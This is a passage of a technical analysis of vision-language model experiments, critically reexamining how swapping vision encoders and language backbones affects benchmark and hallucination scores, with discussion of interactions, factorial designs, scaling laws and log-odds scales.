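| Language backbone | LLaMA-1-7B: 62.5 | Mistral-7B: 67.6 | 5.1 |
| Vision encoder | CLIP-ViT-H: 57.4 | SigLIP-SO400M: 60.7 | 3.3 |

The encoder swap also raised the image resolution, from 224 to 384 pixels. TextVQA gained 5.6 points, captions 4.1, OKVQA 1.7 and VQAv2 1.2. Laurençon and colleagues noticed in early experiments that TextVQA is the most sensitive of the four to resolution, and they attributed its gain to the higher resolution. Without TextVQA, the average gain is 2.3 points.

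The two rows of the table also have no score in common, whereas the score of a shared starting model would appear in both. The best encoder trial (60.7) scored lower than the worse of the two backbone trials (62.5), so something else in the setup probably differed. The 5.1 and the 3.3 are therefore gains over different starting scores, which can affect the size of a gain.

### Was one swap bigger than the other?

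Even with a shared starting point, it would be hard to say what "more" means, because Mistral-7B improves on LLaMA-1-7B by more than SigLIP improves on CLIP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25 per cent, Mistral-7B scores 60.1 per cent and LLaMA-1-7B scores 35.1. On ImageNet, a test of recognising what a photograph shows, SigLIP scores 83.2 per cent and CLIP scores 78.0.

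One could try to correct for this by dividing each gain by the size of the improvement in the part itself.

| Gain in the vision-language model | Backbone swap | Encoder swap |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Per point on the part's own test | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Per 10 per cent reduction in the part's own errors | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The backbone matters more than the encoder in the first row, the encoder matters three times as much as the backbone in the second, and they matter about equally in the third. There is no good reason to prefer one of these corrections, because a point on MMLU isn't comparable to a point on ImageNet.

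Going by the uncorrected figures, a developer with LLaMA-1 and CLIP who had to choose between replacing LLaMA-1 with Mistral and replacing CLIP with SigLIP should probably have replaced LLaMA-1. This doesn't help a developer in 2026 who already has a strong language model and is deciding whether to change the encoder.

Laurençon and colleagues cite a result that seems to suggest the opposite. In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested larger versions of a Google model's encoder and language model. An encoder with about 2 billion more parameters added 3.2 points, and a language model with about 12 billion more added 3.1. The total gains are nearly equal, and the encoder is ahead only per parameter, with 1.6 points per billion against about 0.26.

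Parameter counts don't reliably measure the size of a swap either. Laurençon and colleagues also tried EVA-CLIP-5B, which has 11 times as many parameters as SigLIP but scored slightly lower, at 60.2 compared with 60.7. They suspect that EVA-CLIP-5B's developers had not trained it enough for its size.

One of the two papers compared better and worse networks of roughly similar size, and the other compared larger and smaller ones, so their results don't really contradict each other. For captions and OKVQA, Chen and colleagues also report all four combinations of encoder and language model, and the credit each part gets depends on which one is enlarged first. One of the four models was trained slightly differently, which may explain some of this dependence.

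### Three LLaMA backbones under one recipe

Laurençon and colleagues compared language models from two developers. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compares three generations of Meta's models. The researchers built vision-language models from LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.1, starting with the same CLIP encoder and using the same data and code for all three.

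They first trained the models on SciCap, a set of captions for scientific figures, and then fine-tuned them for three tasks. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions with images. VQA-Scene has yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes. The third task uses questions that specialists wrote about earthquake maps, which the team split by whether the answer is text or coordinates.

| Score (%) | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3.1 |
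|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 71.8 | | 68.4 |
| VQA-Scene | 61.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Seismic, text answers | 78.5 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| Seismic, coordinates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 |

Horawalavithana and colleagues conclude that a newer backbone does not reliably make a better vision-language model, and that the effect depends on the task. They suggest that ScienceQA scores depend mostly on memorising the set form of the explanations, so a better language model adds little. That would explain equal scores, but not a drop of 3.4 points. They also suggest that newer models rely more on the text and less on the image, which could explain a drop, but the experiment does not test this.

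The jump from 0 to 76.5 on coordinates, which the paper presents as a new ability, is less impressive than it looks because of the scoring rule. An answer loses credit in proportion to its distance from the true epicentre and gets none beyond 5,000 kilometres. A score of 76.5 per cent therefore corresponds to an average error of nearly 1,200 kilometres (counting any miss beyond 5,000 as 5,000), not to the share of correct answers.

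For an earthquake 82 kilometres from Pangai in Tonga, the LLaMA-3.1 model gave coordinates about 635 kilometres from the epicentre, which would earn 0.87 under this rule. The LLaMA-1 model listed three towns, starting with Pangai, which is much closer, but it scored 0 because it didn't give coordinates. The question had already mentioned Pangai, so neither answer shows that the model used the map. The newer backbone clearly added the ability to reply with numbers in the required format, and it may also encode Tonga's approximate location.

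### The encoder did not stay the same

The three models' encoders start from the same CLIP checkpoint, but their weights differ after the first training stage. That stage updates the encoder along with the connector and the language backbone, whereas the first stage of the LLaVA-1.5 recipe trains only the connector. Each encoder is therefore adjusted to work with a different language model, although Horawalavithana and colleagues describe the encoder as constant across the three.

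The comparison still shows what happens when a developer starts from a different LLaMA and repeats the whole recipe, but it can't separate the backbone's own contribution from its influence on the encoder. For example, if LLaMA-3.1 gave the encoder less useful training signals on scientific figures, the ScienceQA score could fall because the image features had got worse. Freezing the encoder, or testing the three adjusted encoders with a common backbone, would help separate the two effects.

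The generations differ in several other ways. The LLaMA-3.1 model has 8 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and it is the "Instruct" version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Its ability to give coordinates in the right format could come from that training rather than from better pretraining. The maximum input length also rises from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

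All three models had similar caption scores after the first stage, which the paper cites as evidence that they were equally ready for fine-tuning. The scores were about 0.02 on BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference caption on a scale from 0 to 1. Models of quite different quality could have similar scores this close to the bottom of the scale.

### Which questions each model gets right

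Horawalavithana and colleagues correlated the scores of each pair of models across the questions in a test. A correlation of 1 means that two models succeed and fail on the same questions, 0 means that one model's success doesn't help predict the other's, and a negative value means that one tends to succeed where the other fails.

On the seismic text questions, every correlation is above 0.85. On ScienceQA, it is 0.624 between LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 and 0.526 between LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-3.1. On VQA-Scene, it is 0.907 between LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, but LLaMA-3.1 correlates negatively with both, at −0.266 with LLaMA-1 and −0.209 with LLaMA-2.

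These numbers make it possible to estimate how many answers changed. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and two models have accuracies p and q and correlation r, then

share both get right = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-3.1 on VQA-Scene, this is 0.618 × 0.656 − 0.266 × 0.231 ≈ 0.344. LLaMA-3.1 gets 65.6 per cent right in total, so about 31 per cent are questions that it gets right and LLaMA-1 gets wrong. The same subtraction gives the other entries:

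| Change of backbone | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, LLaMA-1 to 3.1 | 8.3% | 11.7% | −3.4 |
| VQA-Scene, LLaMA-1 to 2 | 2.9% | 1.4% | +1.5 |
| VQA-Scene, LLaMA-1 to 3.1 | 31.2% | 27.4% | +3.8 |

The VQA-Scene figures are approximate because that test gives partial credit. In the last row, swapping the backbone changed the outcome on nearly 59 per cent of the questions, but the average moved by less than 4 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The average score therefore understates how much the choice of backbone matters here.

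Horawalavithana and colleagues take the negative correlations as a sign that LLaMA-3.1 uses visual information differently. They also report that the two older models assign almost 100 per cent probability to every answer, while LLaMA-3.1 averages 73 per cent, and that activations differ greatly in size across the three networks. These measurements show that the models differ internally, but not that the differences are related to their use of visual information.

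A simpler explanation is that the models lean towards different answers, as some probably did on POPE. On a balanced test, a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no have the same accuracy, but their correlation is exactly −1. The 12 examples printed in the paper fit this explanation. LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 both answer yes to ten of them and LLaMA-3.1 answers yes to three, while most human annotators said yes to six. Twelve examples are too few to be conclusive, but anyone with the full set of answers could check this in minutes.

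The averages fit it too. The VQA-Scene data come from *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), which paired scenes so that the same question has the answer yes for one and no for the other. On its balanced test, always answering no scores 63.85 per cent. This is above 50 because the test gives full credit for any answer that at least three of ten annotators gave, so both answers can count as right when annotators disagree. All three LLaMA models score within about 2 points of this baseline. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the questions alone reached 65.98, slightly more than LLaMA-3.1, and their best network with images reached 74.65. The comparison is only approximate because Horawalavithana and colleagues drew their own sample of 1,000 questions, but it gives little reason to think that any of the three models was using the images much.

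Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy for this, which is to count a pair of scenes as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both. The correct answers differ between the two scenes, so a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores 0. Their best network scored 34.73. Scoring the LLaMA models this way would show whether LLaMA-3.1 recognizes more of what is in the image or only answers "no" more often.

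The correlations also affect how far one can trust the averages. The standard error of a difference between two models tested on the same n questions is

√((s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ n)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two models' scores over single questions. When two models fail on the same questions, r is high and most of the item noise cancels. When r is negative, the noise grows. For LLaMA-1 against LLaMA-3.1 on VQA-Scene, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the gain of 3.8 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.9 to 8.5 and could be zero. The smaller gain of 1.5 from LLaMA-1 to LLaMA-2 is better supported, with a standard error of about 0.7. The drop of 3.4 on ScienceQA, over 2,017 questions, has a standard error of 1.0 and is unlikely to be item noise. However, the study reports one trained model for each backbone, so run noise could still have caused it.

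Horawalavithana and colleagues argue that the high correlations on the seismic text questions arise because CLIP can't extract the necessary features, so all three models fail on the same questions. They conclude that a better encoder would help more than a better backbone. That's plausible, but the correlations could also arise because the models share their fine-tuning data and test questions, some of which may simply be hard or have badly worded reference answers. The study used only one encoder, so it couldn't test the claim.

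### What a missing fourth model can hide

With two encoders and two backbones, changing one component at a time means training the baseline, a model with a new encoder and a model with a new backbone, but not the model with both. The invented scores in the second table of the opening section, where encoder and backbone interact, show what can go wrong when encoder P with backbone X is the baseline.

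| | Backbone X | Backbone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 81 (baseline) | 77 |
| Encoder Q | 81 | not trained |

The two changes together scored 89 in the full table, the best of the four results, although neither helps on its own. A researcher who had not trained the combination would reasonably expect it to score 81 + 0 − 4 = 77 and keep the baseline.

More careful measurement of the three trained models would not have revealed this. The interaction is the difference between the encoder's effect with one backbone and its effect with the other:

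(QY − PY) − (QX − PX)

The score QY appears only here, and the other three scores are compatible with any value of it. Predicting QY from them requires assuming that the interaction is zero, which is what needs testing. The Idefics2 swaps lack this fourth score, and the LLaMA study could not have found an interaction between encoder and backbone because it varied only one of them.

### More precision from the same number of runs

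Changing one part at a time requires three models instead of four, which is an advantage if each combination gets a single run. When researchers repeat runs to average out noise, a factorial design estimates main effects more precisely for the same number of runs.

Suppose a group can do 12 training runs, and scores from repeated runs of the same combination have a standard deviation of 2 points. It can train each of the three one-at-a-time combinations four times, or each of the four factorial combinations three times.

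| 12 runs | One at a time | Factorial |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per combination | 4 | 3 |
| Runs compared for the encoder effect | 4 against 4 | 6 against 6 |
| Standard error of the encoder effect | 2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.41 | 2 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.15 |
| Runs compared for the backbone effect | 4 against 4 | 6 against 6 |
| Standard error of the backbone effect | 1.41 | 1.15 |

The factorial design gives more precise estimates because every run helps measure both effects. A model with encoder Q and backbone Y helps compare Q with P and also Y with X. In the one-at-a-time design, the four runs with a new backbone don't help estimate the encoder effect. That design would need six runs per combination, or 18 in all, to reach a standard error of 1.15.

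The advantage of a factorial design grows with the number of parts. With two choices each of encoder, connector and backbone, 24 runs cover all eight combinations three times each. The estimate of each part's effect then compares 12 runs with the other 12 and has a standard error of 0.82. Changing one part at a time spreads the 24 runs over four combinations, so each estimate compares only 6 runs with 6 and has a standard error of 1.15.

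These figures are for average effects. For a developer committed to the baseline backbone, the one-at-a-time design measures the encoder's effect more precisely, with a standard error of 1.41 points rather than 1.63, because the factorial design has only three runs per combination. A factorial design can detect an interaction, but it measures one less precisely than a main effect. With 12 runs, the difference between the encoder's effects with the two backbones has a standard error of 2.3 points. The 12-point interaction in the invented table would be clear, but a 3-point interaction could easily be missed.

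## Whether a better encoder helps more with a larger language model

Testing whether a larger language backbone increases or reduces the benefit of a better vision encoder requires at least two encoders, each paired with at least two backbone sizes. The 210-model grid can't show this because its three backbones are all about the same size. The closest test on a hallucination benchmark is LLaVA-MORE, in which Cocchi and colleagues paired five encoders with language models of 3.8 and 9 billion parameters.

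### What the competing hypotheses predict

A better encoder would help a larger language model more if the larger model can use details in the image features that a smaller one misses. It would help less if the larger model can compensate for poor features by inferring objects from partial evidence. A larger model has also learned more about which objects usually appear together. If it relies more on those associations than on the image, hallucination will increase with model size.

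These invented accuracies show the pattern for each case:

| | Small backbone, weaker encoder | Small, better encoder | Large, weaker encoder | Large, better encoder | Encoder gain, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 80 | 84 | 83 | 87 | 4 and 4 |
| Large backbone uses features better | 80 | 84 | 82 | 90 | 4 and 8 |
| Large backbone compensates | 80 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 4 and 1 |
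| Expectations override the image | 80 | 84 | 74 | 82 | 4 and 8 |

The encoder gain with the large backbone minus the gain with the small one (the difference of differences) is +4 both when the large backbone uses image features better and when its language priors override the image, because clearer features should also reduce the effect of those priors. Only the mean scores for each encoder-backbone pair distinguish the two cases. If language priors are the problem, the larger backbone scores lower than the smaller one with the same encoder, and on POPE most of its extra errors should be incorrect "yes" answers on the adversarial split.

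*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a result that looks like the language backbone compensating for the encoder. CLIP alone scored 83.33 per cent on POPE's random split when it matched images with sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image". LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.33 per cent. But CLIP's matching test compares the sentence with a single summary vector for each image, while LLaVA's backbone receives hundreds of vectors for separate parts of the image. The extra accuracy may therefore come from information already in those vectors. The comparison also doesn't vary backbone size.

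### LLaVA-MORE's POPE scores

Cocchi and colleagues used five language models: Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from Google, Phi-4-3.8B from Microsoft, LLaMA-3.1-8B from Meta, and a version of that LLaMA model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv2 and a variant of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, all with the same ViT-L/14 architecture.

Cocchi and colleagues trained 13 of the 25 possible pairings of five language models with five encoders. They first paired every language model with CLIP, and the POPE scores ranged only from 85.1 to 86.8. They then trained the best small model, Phi-4, and the best medium-sized model, Gemma-2-9B, with each of the other four encoders.

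| POPE | Phi-4-3.8B | Gemma-2-9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (336 pixels) | 85.9 | 86.8 | +0.9 |
| DINOv2 (224) | 85.5 | 85.3 | −0.2 |
| DINOv2 with registers (224) | 85.2 | 84.0 | −1.2 |
| SigLIP (384) | 86.4 | 86.1 | −0.3 |
| SigLIP2 (384) | 86.5 | 86.1 | −0.4 |

With CLIP as the weaker encoder and SigLIP2 as the better one, switching to the better encoder raises the score by 0.6 points with Phi-4 and lowers it by 0.7 with Gemma-2-9B. The difference of differences is −0.7 − 0.6 = −1.3, and compensation predicts this negative sign. With DINOv2 as the weaker encoder and CLIP as the better one, the gains are 0.4 with Phi-4 and 1.5 with Gemma-2-9B, so the difference of differences is +1.1. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2 it is −0.2. The ten scores therefore support either hypothesis, depending on which two encoders one compares.

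By the variance-share formulas, the encoder accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in this table, the backbone for 2 per cent, and interaction and noise together for 19 per cent. However, the scores span less than 3 points, so the encoder's large share corresponds to small differences in score.

The encoders differ much more on other benchmarks, and there the gains are similar at both sizes:

| Gain from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | Phi-4-3.8B | Gemma-2-9B |
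|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| AI2D (school diagrams) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| POPE | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Some of these gains may come from SigLIP2 producing more image vectors than DINOv2 (729 against 256). Even so, if larger backbones were generally much better or worse at using a good encoder, the difference should have been visible in a gain as large as 18 points on TextVQA.

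### Is −1.3 points more than noise?

Taking the POPE scores as accuracies, the standard error of a score near 86 on 8,910 independent questions is 0.37 points. Because POPE's three splits share their yes questions, the effective number of questions is smaller and the standard error is about 0.5. The difference of differences combines four such scores. If the models' errors on single questions have a correlation of 0.5, its standard error is

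2 × 0.52 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.7

A result of −1.3 is therefore less than two standard errors from zero, even before counting run noise. It is also one of the larger differences among the table's ten encoder pairs, and the largest of ten noisy differences will often look big just by chance.

Cocchi and colleagues report one run for each pairing under the standard recipe, but two of their other experiments give a rough idea of run noise. They trained the SigLIP2 models again with three other sets of 558,000 captions for the alignment stage. The POPE scores ranged from 86.5 to 86.8 with Phi-4 and from 86.1 to 86.9 with Gemma-2-9B, and the 86.1 used above is the lowest of Gemma's four. If the averages over the four caption sets replace the single SigLIP2 scores, the difference of differences shrinks from −1.3 to −0.85. (This is a loose check, since the captions may have had a real effect and the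 CLIP models were not retrained with them.)

The other experiment repeats the comparison at higher resolution. The encoder also processed enlarged copies of each image in tiles, and the model pooled the results to keep the number of image vectors the same. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP2 then added 0.5 points with Phi-4 and 0.6 with Gemma-2-9B. The gain was 0.1 points larger with Gemma-2-9B, so the apparent compensation disappeared.

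Cocchi and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that higher resolution helps small models more than large ones, but the evidence is mixed. On POPE, higher resolution added about 1 point on average with Phi-4, the smaller model, and nothing with Gemma-2-9B. On TextVQA, which should benefit most because it involves reading small print, the average gain was 1.4 points with Phi-4 and 2.1 with Gemma-2-9B.

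### Size or model family?

Even a clear interaction in LLaVA-MORE might not have been due to size, because Phi-4 and Gemma-2 also differ in developer and training. Two backbones of equal size can gain very different amounts from better image features. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionWeaver, a module that adds weighted features from five other encoders to those of CLIP, and tests it with Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 backbones of 3 billion parameters each. On AutoHallusion, a benchmark of images constructed to conflict with a model's expectations, VisionWeaver added 3.9 points over CLIP with Llama and 1.1 with Qwen. Size can't explain this 2.8-point gap, which is more than twice the magnitude of the −1.3 in LLaVA-MORE.

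A fairer test of size would use two models from one family. LLaVA-MORE already includes Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with CLIP, and Gemma-2-9B with SigLIP2. Adding Gemma-2-2B with SigLIP2 would complete a two-by-two table, although each cell would still need repeated runs.

### Hallucination benchmarks other than POPE

A brief literature search turned up no study that crosses encoder quality with backbone size on a hallucination benchmark other than POPE. Wang and colleagues compared six single encoders on AutoHallusion, but only with Llama-3.2-3B. In their results, which encoder did better depended on the benchmark. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 raised F1 on POPE slightly, from 86.8 to 87.0, but lowered accuracy on AutoHallusion from 44.3 to 41.5.

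*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It used an image generator to edit photographs so that the correct answer to a question changes. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both versions of the photograph, as in the paired scoring that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Some edits test for errors caused by expectations about which objects appear together (co-occurrence), and others test for confusion between objects that look alike (similarity).

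He and colleagues compared published models with different backbone sizes, and separately compared models with different encoders. They conclude that larger language models reduce co-occurrence errors. Their comparison of sizes covers three model families:

| Pairs answered correctly (%) | Co-occurrence, smaller | Co-occurrence, larger | Similarity, smaller | Similarity, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
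| LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 31.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 9.2 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 39.1 |

A fourth pair, which appears only in other parts of the paper, contradicts the conclusion. LLaVA-1.5's co-occurrence score fell from 34.9 with its 7-billion-parameter backbone to 28.9 with the 13-billion-parameter one, and its similarity score fell from 47.7 to 35.6. The larger version answered yes to 84 per cent of questions, although yes was correct for only half. Stronger expectations may have overridden the image, or this model may simply be biased towards answering yes.

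To test the encoder's effect, He and colleagues compared CLIP at 224 and 336 pixels in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The higher resolution added 1.2 points on co-occurrence and 3.1 on similarity. The percentages in the paper imply about 174 similarity pairs, so 3.1 points is only five or six pairs. They did not test the 13-billion version at 224 pixels, so their results can't show whether the higher resolution helps more with a larger language model.

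*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested models of several sizes from three families in conversations about 200 images. Its results likewise suggest that scaling alone does not reduce hallucination. The paper offers one possible explanation, which is that larger models describe more of the image but no more faithfully. These results are evidence against a large general benefit from size, but the study did not isolate the language backbone or test whether an encoder's value depends on it.

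### Caption loss with four encoder sizes

An older experiment varied both encoder and backbone size but did not measure hallucination. In *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) paired each of four sizes of CLIP encoder with both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They ran only the alignment stage, with the encoder and backbone frozen, on 1 to 10 million image-caption pairs. They measured loss on held-out captions, which is lower when the model predicts their words better.

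Averaging their results over the ten amounts of data from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, gives:

| Encoder parameters | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Loss, Vicuna-13B | Gain from larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 2.071 | 1.982 | 0.089 |
| 304 million | 1.966 | 1.883 | 0.083 |
| 632 million | 1.940 | 1.860 | 0.080 |
| 1.01 billion | 1.942 | 1.865 | 0.077 |

The effects of encoder size and backbone size on the loss are nearly additive. Going from the smallest encoder to the 632-million-parameter one lowers the loss by 0.131 with the 7-billion-parameter backbone and by 0.122 with the 13-billion-parameter one. The gain is 0.009 smaller with the larger backbone, as expected if a larger backbone compensates for a weaker encoder, but a single model's loss often changes by about that much from one amount of data to the next.

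The paper's best-known finding is that the largest encoder brought no further improvement. (According to the text, this encoder did better than the 632-million-parameter encoder on a second dataset, LAION-400M, but the table shows a higher loss for it in all ten comparisons.) The largest encoder classified only slightly more ImageNet photographs correctly than the 632-million-parameter one, 78.4 per cent compared with 78.0, so the result is weak evidence that vision-language models can't benefit from better encoders.

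The experiment also froze the backbone, so its results may not hold for finished models. *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* (Garg and Bas, 2023) tested encoders of 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters with both a frozen and a trained Vicuna-7B backbone. The larger encoder raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers by 5.2 points with the frozen backbone but by only 3.7 with the trained one. Training may have helped the backbone compensate for some of the smaller encoder's weaknesses. An interaction measured in the alignment stage could therefore change after instruction tuning.

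### A law with separate terms for backbone and image

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026) collected far more data on backbone size. They tested 26 published models from the QwenVL and InternVL families, with nominal sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They also resized the images, which changed how many image vectors (visual tokens) reached the backbone. They tested each model on 25 combinations of benchmark and image size, for a total of 650 results.

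They fitted this formula, which they call the Separable Law, to the results:

L = e + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ R^β

L is the share of questions answered wrongly, N is the number of parameters in the backbone, and R is the number of visual tokens. The floor e is the error that would remain if N and R grew without limit. A and B set the size of the two reducible parts of the error, and α and β set how quickly those parts shrink as N and R grow. Zhao and colleagues fitted the five constants separately for each of the 20 combinations of model series and benchmark.

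Increasing the tokens from R₁ to R₂ reduces the error by B ÷ R₁^β − B ÷ R₂^β. This expression doesn't contain N, so the gain in percentage points is the same for every backbone size and the difference of differences is exactly zero. The constants for Qwen3-VL on V* Bench, a test of finding small details, give these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | About 280 tokens | About 4,500 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
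| Backbone of 1.65 billion parameters | 51.0 | 72.3 | 21.3 |
| Backbone of 26.4 billion parameters | 61.4 | 82.7 | 21.3 |

Zhao and colleagues compared this formula with several that allow an interaction. In a multiplicative version, e + K ÷ (N^α × R^β), a larger backbone gains less from extra tokens, as compensation predicts. Its squared error was 53 per cent higher than that of the formula without an interaction. Another formula can approach a bottleneck, in which error depends on whichever resource is scarcest and more tokens help a large backbone most. It also fitted worse, and its best-fitting parameters were far from those that produce a bottleneck. This second comparison is less certain, because they capped the exponents at 3 instead of 10 for the bottleneck formula and acknowledge that their procedure may have missed its best fit.

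The separable formula explains about 90 per cent of the variance in error, but its prediction errors still have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so there could be modest interactions. Adding an interaction term reduced the squared error by 3 per cent, too little to justify 21 extra constants under the criterion used. However, when all groups shared the same exponents, the formula with the interaction term made better predictions for backbone sizes left out of the fit, with a typical error of 5.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the separable formula. With separate exponents for each group, the two were equally accurate. Separability is therefore a good approximation here, but the data don't establish that the interaction is zero.

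The study is also better evidence about the amount of visual input than about encoder quality. InternVL cuts images into tiles according to the image's shape, so resizing hardly changes its token count. That count typically varied only 1.22-fold within a group, while QwenVL's varied at least 34-fold. Nearly all the evidence about how tokens and backbone size combine therefore comes from eight QwenVL models. Larger models in a series may also have different encoders and training, so N does not measure the backbone alone. None of the four benchmarks tests hallucination specifically.

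### Where scaling stops helping

Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through all the sizes and resolutions of a model series, which gave 19,890 histories. In 31 per cent of them, the models were right less than a fifth of the time. The average probability of the correct answer rose by only 0.014 for these questions, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty, between the quarter of configurations with the least computation and the quarter with the most.

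Although the average change was small, scaling made some hard questions easier and others harder. The probability rose by more than 0.05 on 32 per cent of the hardest questions and fell by more than 0.05 on 28 per cent.

The skill a question requires accounts for 37 per cent of the variance in the fitted error floors, and the type of scene in the image for only 8 per cent. More than half comes from particular combinations of skill and scene, and from noise. Reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes had a floor of 0.78, so the formula predicts that models would still get 78 per cent of those questions wrong with unlimited scaling. For identifying objects, the skill closest to POPE, most floors were almost zero. This suggests object recognition could keep improving with scale, but the floors are extrapolated far beyond any model tested.

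### Equal gains in points can be unequal in log-odds

Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used for the scores. A common alternative to accuracy is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A one-point change in accuracy moves the log-odds more near 0 per cent, where it is a larger fraction of the correct answers, and near 100 per cent, where it is a larger fraction of the errors.

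Whether the encoder and backbone appear to interact can depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose a better encoder raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent with a small backbone and from 90 to 95.3 per cent with a large one. The gains are 10 and 5.3 percentage points, which looks as if the large backbone compensates for the weaker encoder. The odds of a correct answer, however, rise from 4 to 9 with the small backbone and from 9 to 20.25 with the large one. Both increase by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The gain in points may be smaller with the large backbone only because there were fewer errors left to remove.

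The reverse can happen too:

| | Weaker encoder | Better encoder | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small backbone | 80% | 84% | 4 | 0.27 |
| Large backbone | 92% | 96% | 4 | 0.74 |

The better encoder raises the small and large backbones' scores by the same number of points, but it removes a fifth of the small backbone's errors and half of the large one's. Measured in log-odds, the improvement is nearly three times as big for the large backbone.

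Changing the scale to log-odds also affects the separable law. For the Qwen3-VL accuracies above, the two equal gains of 21.3 points become log-odds gains of 0.92 with the small backbone and 1.10 with the large one. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a version of their law that adds the two terms in log-odds. For sizes and resolutions within the tested range, its typical prediction error differed from the original's by at most 0.12 points. The effects can't be exactly additive on both scales, but these data aren't precise enough to show which version is closer to the truth. We therefore can't tell from them whether a larger backbone gains as much from more visual tokens as a smaller one or, in log-odds, somewhat more.

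Points are the natural scale for a developer who wants to know how many more questions a model will answer correctly. The claim that large backbones "use features better" has no natural scale, so it is more convincing if it holds on both scales.

The choice of scale makes almost no difference to the LLaVA-MORE results, because the POPE scores all lie between 84 and 87 per cent, where the two scales are nearly proportional. If one encoder scores higher with one language model and lower with another, rescaling that preserves the order of scores can't remove that reversal. SigLIP2 scores higher than CLIP with Phi-4 and lower with Gemma-2-9B under the standard recipe, so the difference must be either a real interaction or noise.

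## Five encoders in all 31 combinations: masking against retraining

Some vision-language models run several vision encoders on every image, in the hope that each supplies details the others miss. Researchers can remove an encoder from these models instead of replacing it. Five encoders can form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of one or more, and in June 2026 a research team reported scores for all of them. The work took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

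The encoders come from Eagle-X5, an open model with a Vicuna-7B backbone. CLIP and ConvNeXt were trained on images paired with text, while Pix2Struct was trained to read screenshots and SAM to outline objects. EVA-02 is a general-purpose image encoder. Eagle-X5 joins the encoders' output vectors end to end, so adding an encoder makes each image vector longer but doesn't add more vectors. A single connector maps these long vectors to the backbone's fixed width. The team trained each combination once with the same recipe, so the connector could adapt to whichever encoders were present.

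Each score is an average over 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about visual detail and spatial layout. None of the 16 is a dedicated hallucination or safety benchmark, so the findings apply only to general performance.

### Capacity and Necessity

The best combination of each size scored as follows:

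| Number of encoders | Best combination | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt | 61.30 |
| 2 | ConvNeXt, CLIP | 62.28 |
| 3 | ConvNeXt, CLIP, Pix2Struct | 62.26 |
| 4 | ConvNeXt, CLIP, Pix2Struct, EVA-02 | 62.22 |
| 5 | All five | 62.54 |

The score hardly changes beyond two encoders. The best pair comes within 0.26 points of the full set with about half the encoder parameters (1.15 billion against 2.27 billion) and half the response time. Its score of 62.28 is probably slightly inflated, because it is the highest of ten pairs while the full set had only one run, but the scores still clearly level off.

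The team summarised each encoder with two measures:

Capacity = score with this encoder alone ÷ score with all five

Necessity = score with all five − score with the other four

| Encoder | Score alone | Capacity | Necessity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.30 | 0.980 | 2.44 |
| EVA-02 | 57.32 | 0.917 | 1.02 |
| CLIP | 54.34 | 0.869 | 0.59 |
| Pix2Struct | 52.56 | 0.840 | 1.02 |
| SAM | 44.16 | 0.706 | 0.32 |

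ConvNeXt ranks first and SAM last on both measures, but the two measures give values of very different sizes. ConvNeXt alone reaches 98 per cent of the full score, yet removing it lowers the score by less than 4 per cent, because the other four encoders together can do most of what it does.

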